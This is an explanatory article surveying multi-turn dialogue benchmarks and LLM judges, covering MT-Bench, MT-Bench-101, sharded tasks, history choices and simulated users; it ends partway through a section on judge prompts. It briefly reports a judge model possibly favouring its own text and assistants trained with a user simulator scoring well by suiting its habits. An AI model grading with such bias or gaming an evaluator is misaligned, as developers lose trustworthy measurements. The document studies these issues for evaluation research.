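# Evaluating multi-turn dialogue with LLM judges: perceptivity, adaptability and interactivity

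## Multi-turn dialogue, LLM judges and the three abilities

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are LLMs that people converse with. Researchers compare these assistants on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. Most early benchmarks consisted of separate questions that each required only one reply. In a real conversation, the user may correct the reply, add a condition, or change the subject and later come back to it. Multi-turn evaluation is an attempt to measure how well a model handles such conversations. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. Since 2023, researchers have usually had another LLM grade the conversation.

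### What changes after the first turn

Suppose a user writes that she is taking her father, who uses a wheelchair, to Porto for two days and would like some ideas. The assistant suggests a museum and a river cruise. She then asks where they will get the best view over the city, and the assistant recommends the top of the Clérigos Tower, which visitors reach by a long spiral staircase. The reply is accurate and answers the question, but it is useless to her. A marker who saw only the last question and answer would have no reason to take off a point, because the fault appears only when someone reads the reply against the dialogue history, meaning the earlier turns that a model sees when it writes its next reply.

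The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this in symbols. If $q$ stands for the user's messages and $r$ for the model's replies, the history before the reply at turn $t$ is $h_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_t)$, and the model chooses $r_t$ given $h_t$. A single question is the special case where the history is just $q_1$. In a live conversation, $r_t$ also influences what the user writes next. The daughter in Porto either has to use her next turn to object, or doesn't notice the problem and queues at the tower.

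A model that answers single questions well may still do poorly in conversation. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the turns of its test conversations as self-contained questions and gave models both versions. Most did worse in conversation, by very different amounts. Llama-2-chat-13B fell from 7.55 to 5.47 out of ten and Vicuna-13B only from 7.10 to 6.45, so the model that did better on single questions did worse in dialogue. These models date from 2023 and their scores are no longer useful, but the reversal is a good reason to test single questions and dialogue separately. Kwan and colleagues also read 200 of the replies whose scores had dropped the most. In 99 the model had disregarded an earlier instruction, in 96 it had been misled by errors earlier in the conversation, and 5 were grading mistakes. Because they chose the worst cases, these shares describe severe failures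 rather than typical ones. *TurnWise* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by having a judge compare a model's reply in a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single question. If the conversational reply wins less than half the time, general weakness at the task can't be the explanation.

### Why a language model does the marking

The cheapest way to mark text is to compare it with a model answer, word by word. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, takes the share $P_n$ of word sequences of length $n$ that a reply has in common with a reference written by a person, and combines the lengths from 1 to $N$ (usually 4):

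$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \log P_n\Big)$$

Here $b$ is a penalty for short replies and the $\beta_n$ are weights. ROUGE, from research on summaries, works similarly. Scoring by word overlap is reasonable for translation, where good answers tend to resemble each other, but good replies in conversation often differ. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a film that evening. In the reference reply, the other speaker declines and asks to do something active. The model instead accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are good, but they share no words, so the model's BLEU score is zero.

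Liu and colleagues then asked people to rate replies and compared the ratings with the metrics. BLEU-4 had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.34 on Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the latter too low to distinguish from no correlation. The ratings of two groups of people correlated with each other at about 0.95. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) later reported negative correlations with human evaluation, −0.88 for BLEU-4 and −0.80 for ROUGE-L, so the systems people preferred tended to get lower scores.

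Human ratings remain the standard for judging other evaluation methods, but they are slow to collect. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) asked trained raters to assess chats of about 30 messages. Raters gave 8 scores to grade a whole chat on general qualities. To record the chatbot's behaviour in detail, they had to mark whether each of its messages showed each of 16 traits, such as contradicting itself or ignoring what the user had just said. With about 15 chatbot messages in a chat, that took about 240 decisions. At this level of detail, a benchmark of 4,000 turns would need 64,000 decisions, and raters would have to repeat the work for every new model.

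Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed to let a strong model stand in for the raters. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare the replies of other models. It may score one reply, choose between two, or check a reply against a correct solution. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives a formal definition:

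$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

The judge model $\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{LLM}}$ receives the material to be judged, $x$, joined to a context $C$ that holds the instructions and any history. It continues that text, and the continuation contains the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$. Because the verdict is generated text, the same reply can get a different grade if the instructions or the judge model change.

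An LLM judge can also explain its verdict, which BLEU cannot. The opening example in the paper by Zheng and colleagues shows why this is attractive and why the explanations need checking. Two models have answered a question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and the user asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B mostly repeats its earlier answer, while Vicuna-13B gives three examples with explanations. GPT-4, as judge, prefers Vicuna-13B's answer and calls it relevant and accurate. The preference is surely right, but Vicuna-13B had written that the purchases may push mortgage rates up, when bond buying ordinarily pushes interest rates down, and GPT-4 did not point out the error.

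### MT-Bench: eighty questions in two turns

MT-Bench, a question set built by Zheng and colleagues, made LLM judging standard. It contains 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge of science and technology, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. In one writing question, the user asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In a mathematics question, the model has to find $f(2)$ for $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$, and then an $x$ for which $f(x) = 0$. Since $f(2) = 0$, a correct answer to the first part also gives an answer to the second.

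This was an advance on single questions, because a model can't rewrite a blog post without referring back to it. But with only two turns, the model never has to remember anything more than one turn old. The user can't change the subject and return to it, and the model can't ask a question, get an answer and then help. The follow-up is also the same whatever the model wrote, so no user objects if it gets $f(2)$ wrong. Li and colleagues therefore class MT-Bench and similar benchmarks as static evaluation, in which the model's replies don't affect what the user does next.

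The overall score also doesn't tell a developer what to fix. A model that loses points on the Hawaii rewrite may have lost track of its earlier post, or it may have kept track of the post but failed to start each sentence with an A. Scores by category help only a little, because the categories are subject areas, and a model can lose track of what the user wanted in any of them. The questions have also become too easy to separate the best models. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hy-MultiTurn* that frontier models were scoring above 9 out of 10 by 2026.

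### MT-Bench-101: three abilities and thirteen tasks

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *MT-Bench-101* to replace the single score with a profile of a model's abilities. The benchmark groups 1,388 dialogues, containing 4,208 turns, under three abilities. Perceptivity is the ability to track, understand and use earlier parts of the dialogue without being misled by them. The assistant in the Porto example lacked it. Adaptability is the ability to revise, defend or extend earlier replies when the user asks for changes, objects or adds conditions. The assistant would need it if the daughter cut the trip to one day or wrongly insisted that the museum was closed. Interactivity is the ability to ask clarifying questions and carry the conversation forward on the model's own initiative, for instance by asking whether her father can manage a few steps. The benchmark divides the three abilities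 into seven sub-abilities, and those into thirteen tasks.

| Ability | Sub-ability | Task | What the model has to do | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptivity | Memory | Context memory | Recall an early detail to answer the current question | 80 |
| | Understanding | Anaphora resolution | Work out what "it" or "these" refers to | 153 |
| | | Separate input | Take the instructions in the first turn and apply them to material that arrives later | 149 |
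| | Interference | Topic shift | Follow a sudden change of subject and drop what no longer matters | 83 |
| | | Content confusion | Answer a question that resembles an earlier one but means something else | 147 |
| Adaptability | Rephrasing | Content rephrasing | Reword the last reply to suit a new purpose or tone | 136 |
| | | Format rephrasing | Recast the last reply in another form, such as a list | 74 |
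| | Reflection | Self-correction | Fix a wrong reply after the user rightly objects | 77 |
| | | Self-affirmation | Stand by a right reply after the user wrongly objects | 73 |
| | Reasoning | Mathematical reasoning | Solve a problem while the user adds conditions | 108 |
| | | General reasoning | Do the same with puzzles and logical problems | 71 |
| Interactivity | Questioning | Instruction clarification | Ask for what is missing from an unclear request | 150 |
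| | | Proactive interaction | Respond to a statement in a way that keeps the user talking | 87 |

The benchmark improves on MT-Bench much more in variety than in length. Its dialogues average 3.03 turns, and those for self-correction and self-affirmation have exactly two. The three abilities carry unequal weight in the overall score because it is the plain average of the thirteen task scores. Adaptability, with six tasks, makes up 46 per cent of the score, and interactivity makes up 15 per cent.

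Bai and colleagues say their scheme draws on logs of real conversations between people and chatbots, and on the study of teaching in educational psychology. The logs are a plausible source, as anyone who has used a chatbot will recognise most of the thirteen situations. The link to educational psychology is weaker. Of the four works they cite for it, two are about detecting objects in images. A third is by Robin Alexander, whose "dialogic teaching" is an approach to classroom talk. Knight (2019), in *A Dialogic stance*, summarises its five features as talk that is collective, reciprocal, supportive, cumulative and purposeful. "Cumulative", which means that teachers and pupils build on one another's thinking, has something in common with perceptivity and adaptability. But Alexander's website presents the framework as a way for teachers to improve their own and their students' classroom talk,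 which is very different from a set of thirteen tests for a chatbot. Bai and colleagues don't trace any particular task back to the framework. They acknowledge that their taxonomy may be incomplete.

### Other ways to divide the same ground

Other researchers categorized the same material differently, which is the best evidence that the three abilities are a choice. Kwan and colleagues drew on the same two collections of logs, ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M (which Bai and colleagues call RealChat), and found four patterns of interaction. In recollection, the user gives a rule or fact early on and expects it to hold, such as a rule that every later reply must begin with a word starting with "c". In expansion, the user asks different questions about one topic. In refinement, the user keeps adding to or changing the instructions. In follow-up, the user asks about something in the last reply.

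These patterns describe what users do, while MT-Bench-101 describes what models should be able to do, and each scheme covers things the other misses. MT-Eval has no category for a model maintaining its position when the user is mistaken, or for asking questions before answering. But its refinement dialogues run to twelve turns, split into two six-turn tasks, with a new constraint at every turn. The closest equivalent in MT-Bench-101 is rephrasing, in dialogues that average fewer than three turns.

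Ye and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, started from failures instead. They studied conversations in which a large Chinese chatbot had gone wrong, and built their benchmark around six dimensions:

- constraint memory, which is keeping hold of a fact the user mentioned in passing
- precise execution of requirements that pile up and change
- constraint synthesis, which is working from the latest valid values after several revisions
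- object localization, which is picking out the right items from a combination of conditions
- action suppression, which is holding back when the agreed conditions for acting have not been met
- reference resolution, which is finding what a distant "it" refers to when a more recent candidate is in the way

In their example of constraint memory, a user mentions in passing that she has a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A list that includes lilies, which are toxic to cats, fails. The dialogues run from 12 to 76 turns, and GPT-5.5, the best of the 22 model configurations they tested, met every requirement in only 41.1 per cent of its responses. MT-Bench-101 also covers memory and reference, but over far fewer turns, and none of its thirteen tasks tests whether a model refrains from acting.

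Starting from failures doesn't settle the matter either. Ye and colleagues checked their six dimensions on a fresh sample of conversations likely to contain problems. Of the 1,354 that contained a substantive fault, 643 (47.5 per cent) fitted one of the dimensions. Most of the rest involved invented facts, tool failures, gaps in expertise or problems with refusals, which they don't count as failures of multi-turn ability.

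To test whether their taxonomy picks out real differences between models, Ye and colleagues ranked the models on each dimension and correlated the rankings. The correlations ran from 0.47 to 0.90, so the six dimensions overlap but are not interchangeable. Bai and colleagues observe, more loosely, that models score similarly on tasks within the same ability. This is hard to accept at the level of the three abilities. Within adaptability, the average over all the models they tested was 8.44 for format rephrasing and 3.61 for mathematical reasoning, and the second score probably has more to do with mathematics than with conversation. The boundaries between the abilities are also unclear. Separate input counts as perceptivity, but in its first turn the model is supposed to ask for the missing material or wait for it, which looks a lot like interactivity.

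Li and colleagues sort the field by task, such as mathematics, coding, healthcare or education, rather than by ability, because abilities "rarely function in isolation". Abilities do often work together, since a good answer in Porto takes memory, local knowledge and perhaps a question about steps. But a developer whose model has failed at trip planning still wants to know which of these was missing, and the three abilities are adequate labels for that.

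### The steps of an evaluation

Whichever taxonomy researchers adopt, they have to take much the same steps, and each involves a decision that can change the result.

1. They write the dialogues and decide which history the tested model will see. This can be a golden context, written and checked in advance and identical for every model, or it can contain the model's own earlier replies. A further language model can also play the user, so that the conversation develops freely.
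2. The tested model writes its replies.
3. A judge receives the history, the reply and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria and score bands, and returns a score. What the rubric should contain depends on the ability. The wheelchair is there in the first message for any judge to find, whereas whether a clarifying question was worth asking is often a matter of opinion.
4. The researchers combine the turn scores into one score per dialogue, and those into a score per model. If the Porto assistant earned 9 for its first reply and 2 for its second, the dialogue scores 5.5 by averaging and 2 by the minimum rule, which takes the lowest turn as the score of the whole.
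5. They compare the judge's verdicts with those of human raters on a sample, and look for the conditions under which the judge goes wrong, long conversations among them.
6. If one judge isn't reliable enough, they bring in a panel of judges or a model trained specially for grading. When they replace a judge, they have to find out whether old and new scores are still comparable.
7. They decide which claims about the models the scores can support.

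## Writing the test dialogues and choosing the history the model sees

GPT-4 wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns in the MT-Bench-101 dialogues. When another model takes the test, the dialogue history contains GPT-4's assistant turns instead of that model's own earlier replies. Both choices affect the scores, and other benchmarks handle them differently.

### From prompt to finished dialogue

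Bai and colleagues wrote a GPT-4 prompt for each of the thirteen tasks, with rules for the dialogue and handmade examples. A general instruction before each prompt named a topic. For separate input, the user had to give only the instruction in the first turn, the assistant had to ask for the material, and the user had to supply it in the second turn without repeating the instruction. For content confusion, GPT-4 had to follow each question with a similarly worded one that meant something different. For self-correction, it had to write a wrong answer, a user reply doubting it, and a corrected answer. For general reasoning, Bai and colleagues supplied a question with its solution, and GPT-4 only had to turn the pair into a conversation.

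GPT-4 produced over 1,000 samples for each task. Five annotators screened every sample and kept only those that all five considered high quality. They removed near-duplicates, questions about current matters such as today's weather or anything after 2022, and dialogues with common-sense errors, offensive content or personal details. They also made sure that each task covered at least ten of the benchmark's 30 topics, which range from medicine and law to gaming and fashion. The final benchmark contains 1,388 dialogues from more than 13,000 candidates. The annotators rejected about 90% of the candidates, but this isn't GPT-4's error rate because they removed near-duplicates as well as faulty dialogues.

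The dialogues are short, averaging 202 words, and the longest has 817. Self-correction dialogues average 79 words and content confusion dialogues 354. Context memory dialogues, where the model has to recall an early detail, average four turns and 236 words, so the detail is never far back. The dialogues are also public, and Bai and colleagues warn that developers could train on them, which would make the test less effective.

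### When one model writes the dialogues and grades them

GPT-4 was also the judge, so it could write a factual error into a supplied reply and later mark down a model that contradicts it. The five annotators guard against this, though Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some mistakes. But annotators who only accept or reject dialogues can't add the kinds of conversation that GPT-4 didn't write. The supplied replies are also in GPT-4's style, so GPT-4 is the only tested model that continues a conversation in its own style.

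GPT-4 came first among the 21 models, with 8.86 out of ten against 8.10 for Yi-34B-Chat. To check for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or its model family, Bai and colleagues had Qwen-72B-Chat grade the top five models again. The order stayed the same, but GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.76 to 0.15. Much of the drop is because Qwen-72B-Chat's scores were closer together, with a range of 0.43 across the five models instead of 1.48. But GPT-4's lead also shrank as a share of that range, from about half to about a third. Five models are too few to tell whether this reflects self-preference.

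The new judge graded replies to the same GPT-4 dialogues, so this check can't show whether GPT-4 gains an advantage from having written them. Testing that would require a second set of dialogues by a different author. Anyone building a new benchmark can easily avoid part of the problem by using one model to write the dialogues and another to judge the replies.

### Three kinds of history

A finished script contains the user's messages and a set of replies. As before, $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ the tested model's reply, and $g_t$ is now the reply in the script. With a golden context, the model at turn $t$ sees

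$$h_t = (q_1, g_1, q_2, g_2, \dots, g_{t-1}, q_t)$$

With a self-generated context, its own replies take the place of the scripted ones:

$$h_t = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, r_{t-1}, q_t)$$

With a simulated user, the history also contains the tested model's own replies, but nobody has written the user's messages beforehand. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe the simulator as a model $\pi_u$ that produces each message from what the user knows and wants ($I_u$), how the user writes ($S_u$) and the conversation so far ($H_{t-1}$):

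$$q_t \sim \pi_u(\cdot \mid I_u, S_u, H_{t-1})$$

$I_u$ must include something the assistant doesn't know. Otherwise the assistant could complete the task in its first reply, and there would be no conversation to test.

| History | User's messages | Replies in the history | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden context | Fixed | From the script | The next reply after a sound conversation | Hides the effects of the model's own mistakes |
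| Self-generated context, fixed user | Fixed | The model's own | Whether the model can build on what it said | Later messages may not fit the replies |
| Simulated user | Written as the conversation goes on | The model's own | How a whole conversation turns out | The simulator may not behave like a person |

The Porto trip shows why Bai and colleagues chose golden context. Suppose the scripted assistant asks whether the father can manage a few steps, and the daughter answers "No, none at all". A model that sees the scripted question can use the answer. If the history instead contained the model's own reply, and that reply had recommended a tram ride, the daughter's answer would make no sense. Bai and colleagues also argue that golden context is fairer, because every model answers from the same point and is scored only on its newest reply.

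The drawback is that the model has to treat text it didn't write as its own. In six of the thirteen tasks (both kinds of rephrasing, context memory, anaphora resolution, self-correction and self-affirmation), Bai and colleagues don't score the first turn, and the model starts from the second with GPT-4's first reply in place. This matters most for self-correction, where the tested model has to correct an error that GPT-4 made on request. The tested model may well have been able to give the right answer from the start. In real use, a model has to correct errors it made because it couldn't produce the right answer, which is probably harder.

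### Why scores rise when the history is golden

Bai and colleagues found that average scores rose from turn to turn in the separate input, instruction clarification, proactive interaction and mathematical reasoning tasks. They suspected that the models were copying the supplied replies. To check, they tested ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model from 2023, on the first two tasks, both with the supplied replies in its history (golden context) and with its own. Scores rose over the turns with golden context and fell with the model's own replies.

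A language model tends to continue patterns in the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. In a separate-input dialogue, for example, the user might first ask for sentences to be made more polite without supplying one, so the model has to ask for a sentence. By the third turn, the history contains a blunt sentence followed by a polite version, and the model only has to repeat the pattern, even if it is no longer following the original instruction. A model can still fail with such an example in its history. After "Tell me the time" had been turned into a polite question, one model responded to "Tell me your name" by apologising for being rude.

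In instruction clarification, the scripted assistant asks a question in its first reply, so the tested model can see in every later turn that questions are expected. The task is meant to test whether the model would ask without that hint. Proactive interaction has the same problem, so in both tasks only the first turn shows what the model does on its own initiative. In mathematical reasoning, the supplied replies show a step-by-step layout that helps with the next step. General reasoning has no standard layout to copy, and scores there tended to fall as the dialogue went on. Bai and colleagues give the inflation of scores through copying as one reason for using the minimum rule, since good marks in later turns then can't make up for a bad mark in the first.

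ChatGLM3-6B's scores fell in the run with its own replies, which suggests that the later turns were not simply easier. But the gap between this run and the one with golden context combines the benefit of good replies to copy with the harm of bad replies that mislead the model. Separating these effects would require a third run with the user's messages and no replies. Results from one small model on two tasks also can't show how large the effect is for other models or tasks.

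### A task revealed piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) made clearer what golden context leaves out by testing models that had to continue from their own replies. It cut instructions from existing single-question benchmarks into pieces called shards. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

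GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the shards of the instruction, chose the one that best fitted the conversation, reworded it and revealed at most one per turn. Whenever the tested model attempted an answer, the system extracted and scored it with the original benchmark's method. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the shards ran out. Laban and Hayashi ran 600 instructions on 15 models, ten times each. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables and summaries of documents, and solving maths problems.

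Models performed on average 39 per cent worse when they received the instruction in shards over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Putting all the shards into one message as a bulleted list preserved 95.1 per cent of the original performance, so the rewording wasn't responsible for the drop. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the drop is out of date.

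Laban and Hayashi then asked whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. If $S$ is the set of scores from ten runs of one instruction, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly what the model achieves on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. A model that scores 100 on all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then scores 100 on six runs and 0 on four, its average drops to 60 and its unreliability rises to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100. Across the experiment, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent, so most of the loss was in consistency. Aptitude is a lenient measure, though, because on the four tasks marked only right or wrong, a model that fails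 eight runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100.

The snowball problem also shows how the models went wrong. After hearing that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, a model may answer three hours. Then it learns that 8 melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. But the first answer and its reasoning are still in the history, and the model may adjust them instead of starting again. Laban and Hayashi found that models answered too early instead of asking questions, relied too much on their earlier attempts, neglected what the user had said in the middle of the conversation and wrote long replies full of assumptions.

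A golden-context test can catch a premature answer but not its effect on later turns. In one separate-input dialogue in MT-Bench-101, the user asked for a synonym of "the following word" without giving the word. A model made up the word "happy" and answered "joyful", and the judge gave it 1 out of 10. In the next turn, the golden history shows the model asking for the word instead, so the mistake lowers one score but doesn't affect the rest of the dialogue. Small differences between runs can't build up either, because every run returns to the same script. They do build up in Laban and Hayashi's sharded conversations. Even with the randomness of both models set to its minimum, GPT-4o's unreliability stayed at around 30 points, compared with 2.8 when it had the full instruction from the start.

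The drop doesn't happen in every long conversation. When the user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate two sentences at a time, the models did no worse than with the whole document, because each pair of sentences could be translated more or less separately. Laban and Hayashi call such tasks episodic, and argue that most multi-turn benchmarks consist of them.

They also believe that the drop they measured is an underestimate, since their simulated user always states the goal first and eventually supplies everything the model needs. That is plausible, but the simulation could also exaggerate the drop. Their simulated user responds to "three hours" by giving the model the next shard, whereas a person might say that this can't be right, which would give the model a reason to start again.

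### How much of the history a reply needs

In a sharded task the model needs almost everything the user has said, but in ordinary conversations it often needs less. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten turns from public logs. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the later turns with the full history and again with much less of it. GPT-5 judged which reply was better in quality and which stayed closer to the topic. One author checked 80 of these comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74.

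For three of the four models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary gave about the same quality as the full history, and so did keeping only the last exchange. Keeping the user's messages but removing every reply gave about the same quality for only one model, and removing the whole history did so for none. "About the same" is a loose standard here, since it allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals. The shortened histories did well partly because 36.4 per cent of the later user messages were new requests that needed no history, such as a request to describe a Christopher Nolan film that was never made. This is a good reason to use scripted dialogues, because over a third of the turns sampled at random from logs like these would effectively be single questions.

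Earlier replies could also make later ones worse. In one conversation, a user had received code for grouping data with the help of UMAP, a method that reduces many variables to a few, and then asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. The model carried over a UMAP setting from its earlier reply and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was left out. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and an automatic check found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3 per cent), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. To test whether length alone was the cause, they took replies with the three most common kinds of pollution, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The pollution disappeared every time. This is evidence against length as the cause, but it is weaker than it looks, because a model can hardly carry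 over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there.

It also matters whose replies the history contains. In the main experiment the replies came from the logs, so the tested models read other models' replies. When Huang and colleagues put each model's own replies into the history instead, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still wrote better answers with the replies than without them, while GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model did better without them. A benchmark that uses a golden context can't show this difference, because the models never read their own replies.

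Like Laban and Hayashi, Huang and colleagues found that models solving sharded maths problems recovered part of the loss when their earlier replies were left out. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, measured this on 48 such problems by giving models the same user messages with and without their own replies. Without the replies, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 68.8 to 89.6 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 6.3 to 35.4 per cent. Llama-4 Scout's rose from 85.4 to 95.8 per cent, which could be chance. The ChatGLM3-6B experiment lacked this comparison, although removing replies also shortens the history. Mistral-7B tended to keep saying that it needed more information even after it had everything. This looks like the copying that raises scores under golden context, except that here the model had only its own bad replies to copy.

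Şenol's other experiment had models track things like a budget or warehouse stock over 100 turns. When models saw the whole history, their accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to about 10 per cent in the first twenty turns, although the questions stayed equally hard. Accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher when a correct summary of the current state replaced the history. A golden context does something similar, since it corrects the conversation history before every turn. A model could therefore do well on a long golden-context test and still become much less accurate in real use.

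A history that contains no mistakes isn't necessarily neutral either. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) tested three small models on 999 yes-or-no questions, each on its own and at the end of conversations of 6 to 21 turns. When the earlier turns contained only procedural confirmations unrelated to the topic, all three models were more accurate in longer conversations. When the earlier turns pushed towards the wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate as the conversation got longer, and it gave the answer "I don't know" less often. The study didn't include large commercial models, but its results suggest that benchmark authors should vary both the content and the length of golden histories.

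### Dialogues that develop without a script

A model can also write the whole conversation during the test. *BotChat* (Duan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) took the first two lines of real human conversations and had one model write both sides from there. In the first version (2023), 14 models continued 547 conversations to 16 lines each, and GPT-4 judged whether a chatbot had taken part and, if so, from which line. GPT-4's own conversations passed as human to the end more than 65 per cent of the time, Vicuna-13B's 55 per cent and InternLM-20B's 36 per cent. Claude 2 did badly, largely because it wrote like an assistant, using 197 tokens (word fragments) per line compared with GPT-4's 30.5.

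This setup is cheap to run and shows how quickly a model's conversation deteriorates when it has only its own text to build on. But the score measures how human the conversation sounds rather than how useful the assistant is, and a helpful but thorough reply lowers it. The conversation also has no user with a goal that the model could fail to meet. GPT-4 was again both the judge and one of the models being evaluated.

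*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) separates the student's actions from the rules for judging the tutor. A simulated student works through a maths problem with the tested model as tutor. Before each student message, the program randomly picks one of nine actions for the student to act out, such as getting stuck, making a mistake, changing the subject or answering ambiguously. The judge then checks the tutor's reply against whichever of twelve rules apply, such as not giving away the solution. Because every action is equally likely, the test covers rare situations as thoroughly as common ones. Real logs would have to be enormous to do the same. However, the student changes behaviour abruptly from one message to the next, and Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked how well such conversations represent real ones.

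They also used golden dialogues to test the judge. They generated 500 in which the tutor deliberately broke the rules half of the time, so they knew the right verdict in advance. The judge was right in 84.4 per cent of 3,145 verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played student, tutor and judge in these dialogues, so this figure may overstate the judge's accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash later replaced Claude as judge of the two best tutors, their order didn't change.

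Live conversations exposed failures that a scripted history would have hidden. In 55 of 100 dialogues, the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced so much gibberish that the conversation no longer fit into its input. With a golden context, each of those replies would have scored badly but been left out of the history for later turns. Technical faults can also affect the scores in live runs. With the longer of two prompts, GPT-5 returned an empty reply in 265 of 650 turns, and its overall score was lower than with the shorter prompt.

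### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users are popular because hiring people is expensive. Dou and colleagues paid about $10,000 for 909 conversations between people and chatbots, about $11 each. Laban and Hayashi estimate that their simulations cost about $5,000 for more than 200,000 conversations, about 2.5 cents each. The saving is worthwhile only if simulated users lead to the same conclusions about the assistants as real people would.

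By default, a language model imitates users poorly. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone who searches for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Its messages were also polite and complete. A classifier scored 0.88 at telling them from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model to be terse or showing it real messages changed the word counts, but the classifier still scored at least 0.85. Only changing the model's weights closed the gap between simulated and real messages.

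*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, which made the task easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulated users also gave more favourable feedback than people did. These results support Laban and Hayashi's view that benign simulated users make models look better than they are. A success rate obtained with a simulated user is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

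Simulated users can be too easy on all the assistants and still rank them in roughly the right order. Dou and colleagues tested this on maths tutoring and document writing by having GPT-4o play the user, then comparing the ratings nine assistants received in these conversations with the ratings people had given them. With a plain prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. When the prompt also described a particular user's knowledge, preferences and writing habits, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3 per cent of the cost of human evaluation. But the descriptions came from the real conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce, so developers without such conversations may benefit less. Human ratings aren't a fixed standard either, since two people who discussed the same writing topic with the same assistant rated the interaction differently 78.5 per cent of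 the time.

The consequences are more serious when developers use simulated users for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained one assistant with each of several simulators and then had people talk to the assistants. The assistants differed depending on the simulator, most visibly on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. An assistant trained and tested with the same simulator could do well by suiting that simulator's habits, and the test wouldn't reveal it.

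### Which history to use

The choice of history depends on what the evaluator wants to know and whether the user's next message would make sense no matter what the model replied.

- **Which model writes the better reply at a given point in a conversation?** Use a golden context, so that all the models start from the same place. Where the supplied replies demonstrate the behaviour under test, as in instruction clarification, rely on the first turn.
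- **Can the model keep a task straight over a whole conversation?** Use its own replies. Fixed user messages are enough if they fit any reply, as "he's trying to get to 60" does. Run each conversation several times, and once more with the model's replies removed, to see how much they cost it.
- **Does the model ask the right questions and get the user what she needs?** The user's next message now depends on the reply, so use a simulated user. Before quoting a success rate, compare the simulator with real people on a sample of the same tasks.

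## Prompting a judge to score a turn

In MT-Bench-101, GPT-4 judges each of the tested model's replies using a new prompt that contains instructions, the dialogue so far and the reply. Each tested model requires 3,615 of these prompts, excluding the first turns that Bai and colleagues don't score, so small choices in the prompt can affect thousands of scores.

### The parts of the MT-Bench-101 prompt

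Bai and colleagues built each prompt from a general opening, a rubric for the task, a closing that fixes the output format and, last, the dialogue. The opening and closing are the same in every prompt. There are twelve rubrics for the thirteen tasks because content rephrasing and format rephrasing share one.

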